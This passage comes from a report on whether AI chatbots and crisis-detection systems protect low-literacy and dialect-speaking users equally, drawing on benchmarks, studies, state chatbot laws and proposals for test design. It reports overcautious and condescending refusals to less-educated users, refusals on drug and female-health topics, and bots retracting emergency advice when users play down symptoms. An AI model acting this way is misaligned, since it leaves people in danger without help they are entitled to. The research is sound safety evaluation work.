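More importantly, a note that a patient has limited understanding is very different from a message the patient wrote. The note gives the model a reason for caution, because the description may be incomplete, and in this experiment all the clinical facts were still there. A patient who writes to a chatbot usually gives no such warning and may leave out some of the facts. A model that responds cautiously to the note could therefore still miss an emergency in a patient's own message.

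An older experiment has the same limitation, but its results point in the opposite direction. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies before multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, all long superseded, answered the misconception questions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. The drop was generally largest for non-native speakers with little education.

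Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native users, compared with 3.6% when there was no user biography. About 44% of its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking. It told one user that the terminology seemed outside their experience "in your small village". It also refused to answer some users' questions on topics such as drugs and female health, where a refusal could leave someone without a warning.

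The questions were identical and well written, however, so the results don't show how models respond to poor writing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also measured accuracy and refusals on quiz questions, not responses to danger, and they acknowledge that their invented biographies may be caricatures. The results are still a reason to check whether a chatbot that remembers personal details treats users differently.

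### When the decisive detail is missing

A triage system must decide how to interpret symptoms the patient has not mentioned. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) describes a test in which every undocumented symptom was entered into one tool as absent, and the simulated patient could not answer "not sure". Under such a rule, the woman with the swollen calf would be recorded as breathing normally until she said otherwise. According to the paper, the evaluation did not cover people with limited literacy or language barriers.

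Models often fail to ask for more information when they need it. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on patient messages that revealed a case in stages. When a message contained too little information to choose a level of care, only 33.5% of replies kept to asking for more, even though the researchers had instructed the models to be brief, safe and focused on action. Many instead recommended care before the patient had given enough information. Advice to see a doctor this week, for example, would be dangerously slow for someone with a clot in her lungs.

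Even when the detail emerges later, a model may not use it. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026), Srirag, Zhao and colleagues had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate urgency at five points in conversations between a nurse and a patient. The ratings depended mainly on the opening exchange, in which the patient gives the main complaint, and deleting later passages made almost no difference.

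In one test, the models could wait for more information before deciding. The best model's agreement with the correct ratings was 0.295, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943. Claude and GPT-5.5 could list warning signs from the later turns when asked, so they had noticed them.

Shuffling the turns of the conversation also changed how closely the ratings matched the correct ones, for every model and at every point. Moving only the main complaint to the end left the final ratings as good as usual. A patient may be at particular risk if she does not know which symptom is the main complaint. If she presents a swollen calf as her problem and mentions breathlessness in passing, the model may base its rating on the calf. This is an inference from the results, because Srirag and colleagues did not compare patients with different levels of health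 knowledge.

Limited knowledge can also lead people to argue against correct advice. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health bots in India, South Africa and Kenya with simulated users modelled on the real ones. Most of the real users had little medical knowledge and did not speak English as their first language. Some knew their medicines only by colour and shape. Others used the Hindi expression "jee ghabrana", which literally means nausea but can also mean feeling generally unwell.

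The bots at first recognised emergencies, then withdrew their advice when users played down the symptoms. When a woman who was 32 weeks pregnant and whose baby was moving less remarked that babies sleep a lot, the bot agreed that a few small movements could be normal. The Kenyan service initially maintained its advice in only 2 of 9 such scenarios, but did so in all 9 after the developers made changes.

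Mittal and colleagues did not run the same scenarios with medically knowledgeable users, who might also have led the bots to withdraw their advice. The same language model simulated the users and judged the conversations, and all six researchers have ties to the testing company or to organisations behind the services. The study still helps distinguish recognising an emergency from protecting the user, because these emergencies would have counted as caught if the test had stopped after the first reply.

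### Real people with limited literacy

Studies of real writers are much harder to find than simulations. *MATRI* (2026) describes a pregnancy chatbot designed for Indian users in settings where health literacy is low. The chatbot recognised 88.5% of emergencies in a set of 150 cases compiled by experts. The researchers also assessed its replies to 781 real questions, but that assessment did not measure how many emergencies it missed among less literate users. Khullar and colleagues measured missed emergencies in real, often informal messages, but compared scripts rather than levels of literacy.

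The study that most closely pairs real writing with measured literacy predates current chatbots. In *Using natural language processing and machine learning to classify health literacy*, Balyan, Crossley and colleagues (2019) tested whether software could identify patients with limited health literacy from their writing. They analysed 283,216 messages that 6,941 Californians with diabetes had sent to their doctors. The patients had also answered survey questions about their health literacy, such as how often they needed help reading medical material.

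The software identified patients with limited literacy only moderately well. Given one patient with limited literacy and one without, its different versions ranked them correctly 61% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The features it used included the variety of a patient's words and the number of adjectives. If hundreds of thousands of messages are such a weak guide to literacy, adding random typos to a fluent message is a poor imitation of limited health literacy. A chatbot that relied on one short message to decide who needed extra questions would probably miss many of the people who needed them.

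Even this collection leaves out some of the people who matter most. In *The Next Frontier in Communication and the ECLIPPSE Study*, which describes the wider project, Schillinger, McNamara and colleagues (2017) point out that patients need enough literacy to convey their concerns in a message at all. Balyan and colleagues then removed non-English messages, messages that a relative or carer had written for the patient, and patients whose messages totalled fewer than 50 words. This word minimum would exclude a patient whose only message was "chest bad, what do".

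## From recognising danger to giving usable help

Once a system has recognised danger, it still has to offer help that the person can use. The most detailed recent study of this step shows how much protection can be lost between recognition and help, but it used only English and does not show whether some speakers lose more than others.

### What models do after recognising a crisis

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Most of the team work for Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of each conversation. A language model then drafted a checklist of what a good reply should do, and the clinician reworded most of the items and added others. A typical checklist has about ten items, such as acknowledging the danger, calming the user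 or naming a particular crisis service. Each model went through every conversation three times. Three of the 25 models also judged, by vote, whether each final reply satisfied each item. Their verdicts matched those of individual clinicians slightly better than the clinicians' verdicts matched one another.

In 36,337 conversations, the models satisfied every item about recognising the crisis, but in 12,824 of these (35.3%) they missed at least one item about resources. This rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

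Nix (2026) described the result in a *Time* report, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, as a frequent failure to refer users to resources. This overstates the finding, because a reply can miss one resource item and still direct the user to a human. Rein and colleagues examined 200 randomly selected conversations with a missed resource item to see what help the models had offered.

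| Help offered | Share of the 200 conversations |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere | 77.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service in the final reply | 58.5% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

The models gave no route to human help in about 2% of the crises they recognised (5.5% of 35.3%), assuming that every conversation with no missed items offered such a route. The figure is approximate because a language model did most of the coding and one of the researchers checked 20 of the 200 conversations.

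Most of the 35.3% therefore consists of vague or incomplete referrals, such as advice to talk to someone when the clinician wanted a specific service. Such advice may be enough for a user who already knows whom to call, but it could leave a recent arrival to the country less protected, because she may not know that a crisis line exists. In 21% of the sampled multi-turn conversations, the model had mentioned a route to help earlier but left it out of its last reply. Users who speak to the model have to remember that route, because they can't scroll back to it as they could in a typed conversation.

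The 35.3% also leaves out every conversation in which the model missed a recognition item. The study's counts imply that models satisfied every recognition and resource item in only about 44% of conversations. This is a strict standard, and the judges scored only the final reply, although they could read the whole conversation. A model that identified the danger but did not name it could fail a recognition item, and the clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply had to name it.

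Rein and colleagues did not compare language varieties. They asked the clinicians to imitate distressed users, including their imperfect syntax, but no conversation appears in both a standard and a non-standard version. The study therefore gives no reason to assume that the drop in performance between recognising danger and giving usable help is the same for everyone.

### Why models stop short

A lack of ability does not seem to be the main reason for the missing referrals. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models their own replies that had missed an item, each beside a reply that satisfied it, and asked which was better. They then revealed the item and asked which reply satisfied it. For 85% of the missed items, weighted by importance, the model had not preferred the satisfactory reply but could then identify it. For 4.1%, it could not tell the two replies apart. When the missed item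 concerned resources, 39.4% of the models' explanations explicitly defended leaving it out.

This preference was partly for a style of writing. The models chose the alternative 10.4% of the time when it was a clinician's revised reply, but 34.0% of the time when another model had written it. They also disagreed with clinicians about what a good reply contains, and the experiment cannot show who was right.

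The models did only slightly better as the danger grew, earning 70.0% of the available points when a user was planning self-harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting on the plan. The median model avoided harmful content 94.5% of the time but satisfied only 46.0% of the items about calming the user. A test that counts only harmful replies would not detect this weakness.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of attempts, leaving the user without a reply. Rein and colleagues attribute this to a content filter. The rate was 34.2% for users whose agitation was escalating and 15.3% for those with uncontrolled anger, but only 0.8% for users planning suicide. The next version, Fable 5.1, had an overall rate of 1.7%. The team accessed the models through a developer interface, so the results may differ in the consumer app.

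A filter that reacts to apparent hostility could be especially bad for speakers of African American English, since Dorn and colleagues found that emotion classifiers wrongly detect anger in it more often. A similar error in a content filter would leave a despairing user without an answer. Neither study tested whether this happens.

A model can also withdraw gradually. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 American therapists and trainees played invented clients who disclosed seven risk factors one after another. As the disclosures accumulated, OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation, contrary to clinical guidance. Every turn added a risk factor, so the study cannot separate the effect of growing risk from that of a longer conversation. The result also comes from only one model,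 an open model from early 2025.

Newer models may behave differently. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 variants of leading models. It found that newer models respond much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. An indirect expression in an unfamiliar dialect might be another such case, though role-play is hard for reasons unrelated to dialect.

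### What makes help usable

A reply protects someone only if she can read it, understands how urgent it is and can reach the service it recommends.

Long replies can make help harder to use. In the tests by Rein and colleagues, longer replies to the same conversation tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.43) because they had more room to satisfy items on the checklist. The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across the models. Someone who reads English slowly, at 100 words a minute, would need more than seven minutes to finish a reply of that length, and the crisis number might be in the last paragraph.

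A short reply can contain a referral almost as easily as a long one. Among replies that recognised the crisis, the shortest quarter missed a resource item 36.5% of the time and the longest quarter 33.7%. A developer could therefore shorten replies for people with limited literacy and score only slightly worse on this measure, although the total score might fall.

The warning must also stay urgent when translated. A translation can be correct in every word and still leave a mother thinking she can wait until tomorrow morning. In English, "you should go to hospital" can be an order or a suggestion, depending on context. The usual Hindi equivalent of "should" is "chahiye", which makes the sentence sound like advice. "Abhi aspatal jaiye", which means "go to hospital now", makes the urgency clearer.

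Dialect requires the same care. A chatbot that answers Jamaican Patois in formal English may be hard to follow, but one that imitates Patois badly may seem to be mocking the user. Plain words and short sentences reduce both problems. Someone who speaks a language but never learned to read it can't use even a perfect written translation, so the system would have to speak its reply.

The last requirement is a service whose staff can understand the caller. A chatbot might tell a woman in fluent Nepali to ring a crisis line, then give her the number of one where nobody speaks Nepali. She would have to describe the emergency again in a language she can barely use. The resource items that Rein and colleagues scored assume services in the United States, so a high score doesn't show that a model can find suitable help elsewhere.

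### A translation tool for texts to 911

Machine translation could let a dispatcher and a person in danger communicate without a shared language. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) examines such a tool at an emergency call centre serving an Ohio city of 900,000 people. The tool was supposed to translate text messages sent to 911 in 55 languages. Court and Elsner work at Ohio State University, and Downing is a social worker who leads a team of advocates for immigrant and refugee victims of crime.

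Court and Downing visited the centre in September 2025 with two colleagues, a native Arabic speaker and a native Nepali speaker. They brought phrases from real text messages to see how the tool handled dialect, misspellings, abbreviations, idioms, ambiguous references and mixed languages. Both colleagues had trouble texting 911 in their own language.

In Arabic, the tool was meant to work only with Modern Standard Arabic, but people usually text in their own dialect. Dialects may use different words and spellings, which caused clear problems for the tool.

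The tool recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script. Most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community whose members text almost exclusively in Latin letters. The colleague who tested the tool was not sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and could not find all the characters he needed. Messages in non-Latin scripts also reached the centre only through one mobile network, AT&T, so neither script would have worked for Nepali speakers on other networks.

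The dispatcher saw the original message beside its translation but usually could not read the original, and so could not tell whether the translation was right. The service did not tell the sender that a machine was translating, which language it had detected or what the dispatcher was reading, so the sender saw what looked like an ordinary exchange with another person.

This arrangement hides errors from the person best placed to notice them. Court and colleagues point out that someone texting in Nepali is more likely to know some English than a dispatcher is to know Nepali. If the texter could see that her message had been translated as "my brother is sleeping" when she meant that he would not wake up, she could correct it. Showing the translation could also slow people down or confuse them in an emergency. Court and colleagues accept that this needs testing, but argue that texters should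 see the translation by default until then.

The call centre knew little about the tool. The tool's supplier used a Microsoft translation service and had given the staff no evaluation data. Nobody measured whether the tool shortened response times, its stated purpose, and no human translator checked its output, even afterwards.

People with limited English already had a better option than texting if they could speak safely, which someone hiding from an attacker cannot do. The city provides human interpreters for voice calls and used them for about 4,000 of its 670,000 emergency calls in 2024. Staff prefer voice calls because they can hear distress and background noise, and dispatchers ask people who text whether they can call instead. But a local news report told residents that they could text in their own language instead of relying on interpreters. Although the texting tool was meant to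 add to the interpreters, such advice could lead people to replace them with a machine that cannot read their writing.

Court and colleagues' study shows that a service can list a language as supported and still be unable to handle the way local people write it. They describe one visit and two languages, and the tool may have changed since then. They did not count errors, and their study cannot show how many emergencies the tool mistranslated or whether any caller came to harm.

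### The case against escalating more

One response to missed emergencies is to escalate more readily, but a wrong escalation can also hurt people. Police may arrive at the home of someone who was joking. A message to a parent may reveal a secret the child had good reason to keep, or warn an abuser that the child has been talking. People who experience this may stop confiding in the system, and so may their friends.

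These harms may be greatest for the communities whose emergencies the system already misses. In Jamaica, "mi dead wid laugh" expresses amusement, but a detector that does not recognise the expression could flag it as a sign of danger. A police visit may frighten an immigrant family more than their neighbours, particularly if someone in the house lacks secure legal status. If the officers do not speak the family's language, the family may be unable to explain the mistake. Lowering a detector's threshold for a dialect could therefore lead to more rescues of its speakers but also more frightening police visits.

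A missed emergency can be fatal, whereas people usually recover from an embarrassing false alarm. This is a strong argument for showing a crisis number but a weaker one for sending the police. Suppose that one user in a thousand is in danger and that a detector has group A's error rates from the earlier example, recognising 90% of people in danger and wrongly flagging 4.7% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would find 90 of the 100 in danger and flag about 4,700 who were safe. If the system shows a phone number to everyone flagged, most of the 4,700 lose a few seconds. If it sends police instead, officers visit more than fifty safe households for every person in danger they reach.

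How much evidence a system needs before it acts depends on the action. Fairly weak evidence is enough for a system to ask whether someone is safe, because a mistaken question does little harm and the answer may resolve the doubt. Connecting a user to a crisis line at her request also carries little risk. Contacting a relative or the police without her consent requires much stronger evidence, ideally including the judgement of a person who understands the way she writes.

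Even the mildest action can do some harm. A user who mentions a bad week and gets only a hotline number may feel dismissed. Judd and colleagues raise a similar concern, that a person may take a model's withdrawal as rejection and stop looking for help. The number works better in a reply that also responds to what the person said.

California's latest chatbot law makes a similar distinction for children. The governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and its main duties begin in July 2027. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The signed text, on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026), is narrower. When a company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a parent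 whose account is linked to the child's, provided that this does not risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line such as 988, the US national number, or do both.

The exception for serious harm protects a child whose parent is the danger only if the company can recognise that danger from what the child has written. A system that detects a child's despair but misses how she describes a violent stepfather in her dialect might notify the wrong adult.

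### What state laws require

Laws on chatbots increasingly require companies to look for signs of crisis. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve state laws, all of which require a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Most of the laws cover only chatbots that sustain a relationship with a user, and nearly all exempt chatbots with narrow business functions.

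California's main law in this area, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), bars companies from offering a companion chatbot unless they maintain a crisis protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a service such as a suicide hotline. Companies must publish the protocol's details and use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts. The law does not require companies to test the protocol in different languages or varieties, or to give the referral in a language the user understands. It also exempts stand-alone voice assistants that do not sustain a relationship or produce replies likely to stir emotion, so it may not cover some devices that people speak to instead of typing.

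From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. This number could mislead. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users in crisis who write standard English and 1,000 who write romanised Hindi, and it refers 900 of the first group and 500 of the second. The company would report 1,400 referrals, and readers couldn't tell from that total how many people the chatbot missed or that it missed more of those writing romanised Hindi. If the company improved detection in romanised Hindi, the count would rise, and readers might think more users were in crisis.

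The law even bars companies from including the missing detail in the official report. The report must give the number of referrals and describe the company's protocols, and it may contain "only the information listed". A company that had measured its miss rate for each language could publish the results elsewhere, but not in this report. Earlier drafts of the bill would have required outside audits. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, amendments replaced these with self-reporting, and the bill lost some of its support over this and other changes.

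New York's statute, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and a referral to a crisis service when the system detects them. Like SB 243, it does not require testing by language or variety. A lawyer might argue that efforts are not reasonable if they fail everyone who writes in a common dialect, but the text does not settle this.

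SB 1119 brings back independent audits for chatbots that children use and requires companies to assess the risks to children before releasing a new version. These audits and assessments could reveal unequal protection, particularly because the harms to assess include unlawful discrimination. But the sections on risk assessment and crisis response do not require a comparison between language groups. According to another analysis from the California Legislature, an earlier draft would have made companies consider how risks differ between age groups, but the final section on risk assessment omits this requirement. From 2028, companies must also test every two years whether "representative samples" of children and parents can find and use the safety features. Such a sample might include families who speak little English, but the test covers menus and controls, not whether the chatbot recognises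 danger.

Colorado has come closer to regulating the language of the help itself. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), which would implement the state's chatbot law, would require companies to write notices in plain words and in the language the company ordinarily uses with each user. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a hearing on the draft for 26 October 2026. The requirement appears to cover crisis referrals, because it applies to all communications under the section of the law that contains them. It might not help someone who writes romanised Nepali to a chatbot that ordinarily answers in English.

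The draft also defines an evidence-based method for measuring suicidal thoughts as one that researchers have tested for sensitivity (recall) and specificity (the share of people not at risk whom it correctly clears). The definition does not require separate results by language. Its examples are established clinical tools, including the question about suicidal thoughts in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Researchers validated that question on people who answered it directly, but a chatbot usually has to infer suicidal thoughts from a conversation about something else. A company could therefore cite the questionnaire's good record without knowing how many people its own software misses in any language.

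## What a test of equal protection must contain

A company can't use existing crisis tests to find out how many people its software misses in each language variety. Most use only English, and the major ones don't report results separately for each variety.

### What current crisis tests leave out

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests a filter made by Verily, a health company that employs eight of the nine researchers. The filter first checks whether a message reports any crisis, then identifies which kind. Language models wrote 1,800 short English messages, half of them about crises such as suicide, abuse and psychosis, and two clinicians labelled the messages.

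Among the 898 messages that the first stage had flagged, the filter recognised 96.7% of those about suicide (95% confidence interval 91.9% to 98.7%). Over all 1,800 messages, recall was 94.4% (89.0% to 97.3%). The counts imply about 125 messages about suicide. The filter flagged four of these as crises without identifying suicide and missed three. Those three matter most for protection, because a user whose crisis gets the wrong label may still receive help.

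More than half of the messages contained errors in spelling, grammar or punctuation, and 46% contained texting abbreviations such as "u" and "bc". Nelson and colleagues could have compared results for messages with and without errors, but they reported results only by type of crisis. Even so, the comparison would have been weak, because the filter missed only nine crisis messages.

The messages were also fairly easy to classify. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk openly, and the harmless ones covered subjects such as appointments and insurance. The filter's false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 14.1% on 794 human-written messages from a different collection.

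*MHDash* reports results by level of risk, type of concern and the user's intent, but not by language variety. The readability filter that Zhang and colleagues used probably removed much of the variation anyway, since one of its formulas, Flesch–Kincaid, depends heavily on sentence length. A 200-word post with no full stops counts as one sentence and gets a score equivalent to nearly 80 years of schooling. *DistressBench* reports results by age, intent and stage of crisis, and shows almost no difference between minors and adults (70.7% and 71.0%). Rein and colleagues could have compared language varieties in the same way if they had collected messages written in them.

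The audit by Egal and Taskin found a more basic omission: few safety categories concern the user's own situation. Of the 144 categories that they could classify, 104 describe what a model says, 25 describe what a user intends, and only 15 describe the user's situation. In 10 of those 15, the AI system is the source of the harm. One child-safety benchmark has a category named after domestic harm and neglect, but its definition covers what the model must not say. A developer who takes a test's categories from these lists will have no category, in any language, for a child whom an adult is hurting.

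Egal and Taskin wrote their own test disclosures in informal English, such as "mums bf was in a mood again". They had no standard English versions for comparison, so their results can't show whether the informal writing made the disclosures harder to recognise.

### One emergency in several forms

To compare varieties fairly, a tester can describe the same situation in several ways. Suppose a caregiver reports that a newborn has stopped feeding and is hard to wake, which is an emergency. The messages in this table are invented.

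| Form | Message | Compare with | Difference tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English | My baby is nine days old. She hasn't fed since last night and she's hard to wake. | – | – |
| African American English | My baby nine days old. She ain't fed since last night and she hard to wake up. | Standard English | Dialect |
| Misspelled | my baby is nine days old she hasnt fed sinse last nite an shes hard to wake | Standard English | Spelling and punctuation |
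| ASR transcript | my baby is nine days old she hasn't said since last night and she's hard to wait | Correct transcript of the same recording | Transcription errors |
| Hindi in Devanagari | मेरी बच्ची नौ दिन की है। उसने कल रात से दूध नहीं पिया है और उसे जगाना मुश्किल हो रहा है। | Standard English | Language |
| Romanised Hindi | Meri bachchi nau din ki hai. Usne kal raat se doodh nahi piya hai aur use jagana mushkil ho raha hai. | Hindi in Devanagari | Script |
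| Hindi mixed with English | Meri baby nine days ki hai. Usne last night se feed nahi kiya hai aur use jagana difficult ho raha hai. | Romanised Hindi | Switching languages |

Each comparison should change only one thing. If a tester compared romanised Hindi with English, a higher miss rate could come from either the language or the script. Comparing the romanised message with its Devanagari version isolates the effect of script. The mixed message uses Latin letters, so it should be compared with a message that also uses them.

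Both versions must also contain the same facts. If the dialect version leaves out that the baby is hard to wake, the comparison tests missing information as well as dialect.

For the ASR version, the tester should record people and transcribe the recordings with real software, because invented errors may not resemble the ones the software makes. The recordings should include speakers of both the standard variety and the dialect. Otherwise, the test can't show whether transcription fails one group more often.

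Real users often combine these features, so the test also needs some combinations, such as a misspelled message in dialect.

The test needs many emergencies besides the newborn's, including overdoses, chest pain and threats from a partner, because rewording the newborn's case a hundred times would add little information about the others. In the hate-speech tests run by Sabadin and colleagues, each language had about 140 sentences of implicit hate but only about 20 underlying templates, and the number of templates limited the precision of the results.

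### A harmless counterpart for each emergency

A system that labelled every message about a newborn an emergency would miss none of the messages in the table. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* describes two similar classifiers, which recognised every at-risk call only because they labelled all calls as at risk.

Each emergency therefore needs a harmless counterpart in the same variety and with similar wording, such as "My baby is nine days old. She hasn't stopped feeding since last night and she's hard to put down." Newborns often have spells of very frequent feeding. But constant feeding can also mean that a baby is getting too little milk, so a clinician might want the message to add that the baby has plenty of wet nappies. All the other versions would then need the same detail.

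Sabadin and colleagues recommend such pairs and give an example in which even the words are identical. "Don't tell your mum about our chats" is a warning sign when an unknown adult writes it to a 13-year-old, but not when an older sibling writes it while planning a surprise present. They know of no public dataset with pairs like this for grooming, coercion or scams in any language.

*Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) uses a different control. It compares conversations containing signs of distress with the same conversations without them. This shows whether a system offers support to everyone. It is less useful for finding a system that reacts to alarming words without understanding them, so a test also needs conversations with similar wording but no distress.

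The counterparts also give a false alarm rate for each variety. If a system misses more emergencies in a dialect, that rate helps show whether the system's threshold is too high for that dialect or the system is worse at telling danger from ordinary talk in it.

The tester should record separately whether the system recognised the danger and whether its reply gave usable help. For the newborn, a reply passes only if it tells the caregiver to get emergency care now, in language she can follow. A test of protection must count missing advice as a failure. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* already scores recognition and action separately, but its overall rating is "green" whenever a chatbot does nothing harmful, even if it does nothing protective.

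### When the dialect is artificial

A language model can write hundreds of dialect messages in minutes, but they may be caricatures. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) examined African American English in twelve collections of training text. In C4, a widely used collection of web pages, more than a quarter of the texts in the dialect could reinforce harmful stereotypes if models reproduced them. A model that learned the dialect partly from such texts may write a stereotype of it.

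Better generators reduce the problem. *DialectLLM* (2026) describes one that produces the same English conversation in several dialects, varying vocabulary, spelling and grammar. Annotators preferred its output to that of a recent earlier system about 99% of the time. This is a large improvement, but comparing two generators doesn't show that either writes the way people do.

Artificial dialect can also be too mild. In a supplementary check, *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) measured how many characters changed when a sentence was rewritten from the standard variety into dialect. Two versions of a generator changed only 45% and 56% as much as human writers did. A test built from such text could make a system look fairer than it is, while exaggerated dialect could make it fail on spellings that nobody uses.

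Speakers of the variety should write the test messages. They should work from a list of facts or a picture, because people who convert a finished sentence into the variety tend to keep its structure. Other speakers can then read these messages mixed with real ones and say which sound false. Several people should write in each variety, so that the results don't depend on one person's style.

When people write their own messages from the same facts, the dialect and standard versions match less exactly because they differ in length and emphasis. A clinician who understands the variety, or who works with a speaker of it, should check that no important fact is missing. The writers of the standard versions should also be free to use their own words. Otherwise the test would compare natural dialect with unusually tidy standard English.

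### Who decides the correct label

In the matched cases, the situation determines the correct label before anyone writes the message. For example, the newborn needs emergency care whatever grammar her mother uses. Real messages don't come with a label set in advance, so someone has to read them and decide what they mean.

An annotator may misread the variety. Sabadin and colleagues cite an experiment by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive after learning that its author probably spoke African American English. The wording was the same, so part of the error lay in how people read it. Native speakers can also disagree with a test's official labels. When French annotators checked the sentences in the hate-speech test, they labelled 55% of the officially harmless ones as hateful.

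High agreement doesn't prove a test is good either. The two clinicians in the Verily study agreed almost perfectly (0.99, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but most of the crisis messages they read were explicit.

To reduce this problem, two speakers of the variety can independently write down what a message reports, and clinicians can then judge its urgency from those notes without seeing the original. If the speakers disagree, the language is probably hard to interpret, whereas clinicians who disagree about the same notes are disagreeing about the medicine. The notes may lose tone, which matters when a message hints at suicide, so clinicians who speak the variety should read such messages directly where possible.

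Experts must also decide what counts as an adequate reply. Two mental-health support workers did this for Peart and colleagues and agreed in 15 of 18 cases. In the other three, the researchers used the less demanding expectation. This makes a recorded failure harder to dispute but may count some poor replies as adequate.

Judging each reply in a conversation, instead of only the last, is even harder. Rein and colleagues asked clinicians to do this for short conversations, nearly all with three user messages, but stopped when agreement was only about 0.03, barely above chance, compared with 0.64 for final replies. A tester will therefore get more reliable results by asking whether the person had received adequate help by the end.

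Many tests now use a language model to score replies. The model's scores in Peart and colleagues' test closely matched a researcher's on 80 replies, but those replies were all in English. A model that misinterprets Jamaican Patois could approve a reply that a Jamaican reader would find useless, so testers need to check the model's scoring in every variety.

### Gradual disclosure and fear

Most test messages state the whole problem at once and calmly. People in danger may mention it in pieces while asking about something else.

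Peart and colleagues tested this with a scripted conversation containing 21 everyday messages from a user. In one version, the last message contained five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In the other, the same five signs appeared one at a time, in every fifth message. The table shows how often the final reply met the support workers' standard.

| Model | Signs together | Signs spread out |
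|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers themselves hardly changed their expectations when the signs were spread out. The researchers had lightly edited the signs to combine them into one message, but the gap remained when they kept the original wording.

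The figures may still overstate the problem. Only the last reply counted, so a model that had earlier urged the user to get help could fail for not repeating the advice. The researchers also turned off the models' reasoning and used no system prompt, whereas consumer apps may have further safeguards.

The conversations were all in English, in the voice of one young person, so they provide no evidence about dialect. But the same design could be used to test equal protection. The caregiver might first say that her baby is sleeping a lot, then ask how to store milk the baby didn't want, and finally mention that the baby feels floppy. A tester could write this conversation in two language varieties and check whether spreading the warning signs across several messages harms speakers of one variety more. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) similarly keeps the details of a scenario fixed while varying how openly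 a simulated teenager talks about them. Language variety could be another factor.

Results from single messages do not reliably predict results from longer conversations. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), DeepSeek-V2-Lite ranked third on single messages but eighth in longer conversations.

Fear is harder to reproduce, since researchers can't put people in danger to record how they speak. They can use actors, ask volunteers to type quickly on a phone, or obtain permission to study past emergency calls. Actors may exaggerate, so real calls are an important check on acted ones.

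### Why a test also needs real messages

Real users write things that a tester would be unlikely to invent. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the six researchers. One user had a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm or suicidal thoughts and colours showed how close she was to acting. When she later used only the code, Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag it, but the chatbot interpreted it correctly and gave her crisis resources.

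To look for missed crises, the team had a language model search the conversations for signs of suicide or self-harm, and it flagged 800. Psychologists then read the roughly 340 that Ash's classifier had not detected and found a real risk in 80. The chatbot had provided crisis resources in 77 of these. The other three involved self-harm, and in one the only sign was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message.

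Three is a minimum, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge, because the psychologists did not read the other 19,200 conversations. This is especially serious for a comparison of language varieties. If both the classifier and the searching model miss emergencies described in a dialect, no psychologist reads those conversations, and the system appears to serve the dialect's speakers well. Speakers of each variety should therefore also read a random sample of conversations that no software flagged. Because a random sample will contain few emergencies, they could also search for local expressions of distress.

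Stamatis and colleagues also ran four published safety tests and found much higher failure rates than in real use. This doesn't show that artificial tests exaggerate danger, because the published tests measured different failures and ran without the safety classifier. One of them, for example, counted direct answers to questions about suicide, whereas the study of real conversations counted missing crisis resources.

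Real messages differ in content as well as form, as the maternal-health messages from India did, so a gap may come from either. Matched messages hold the content constant, but they can't show how often the problem arises in practice.

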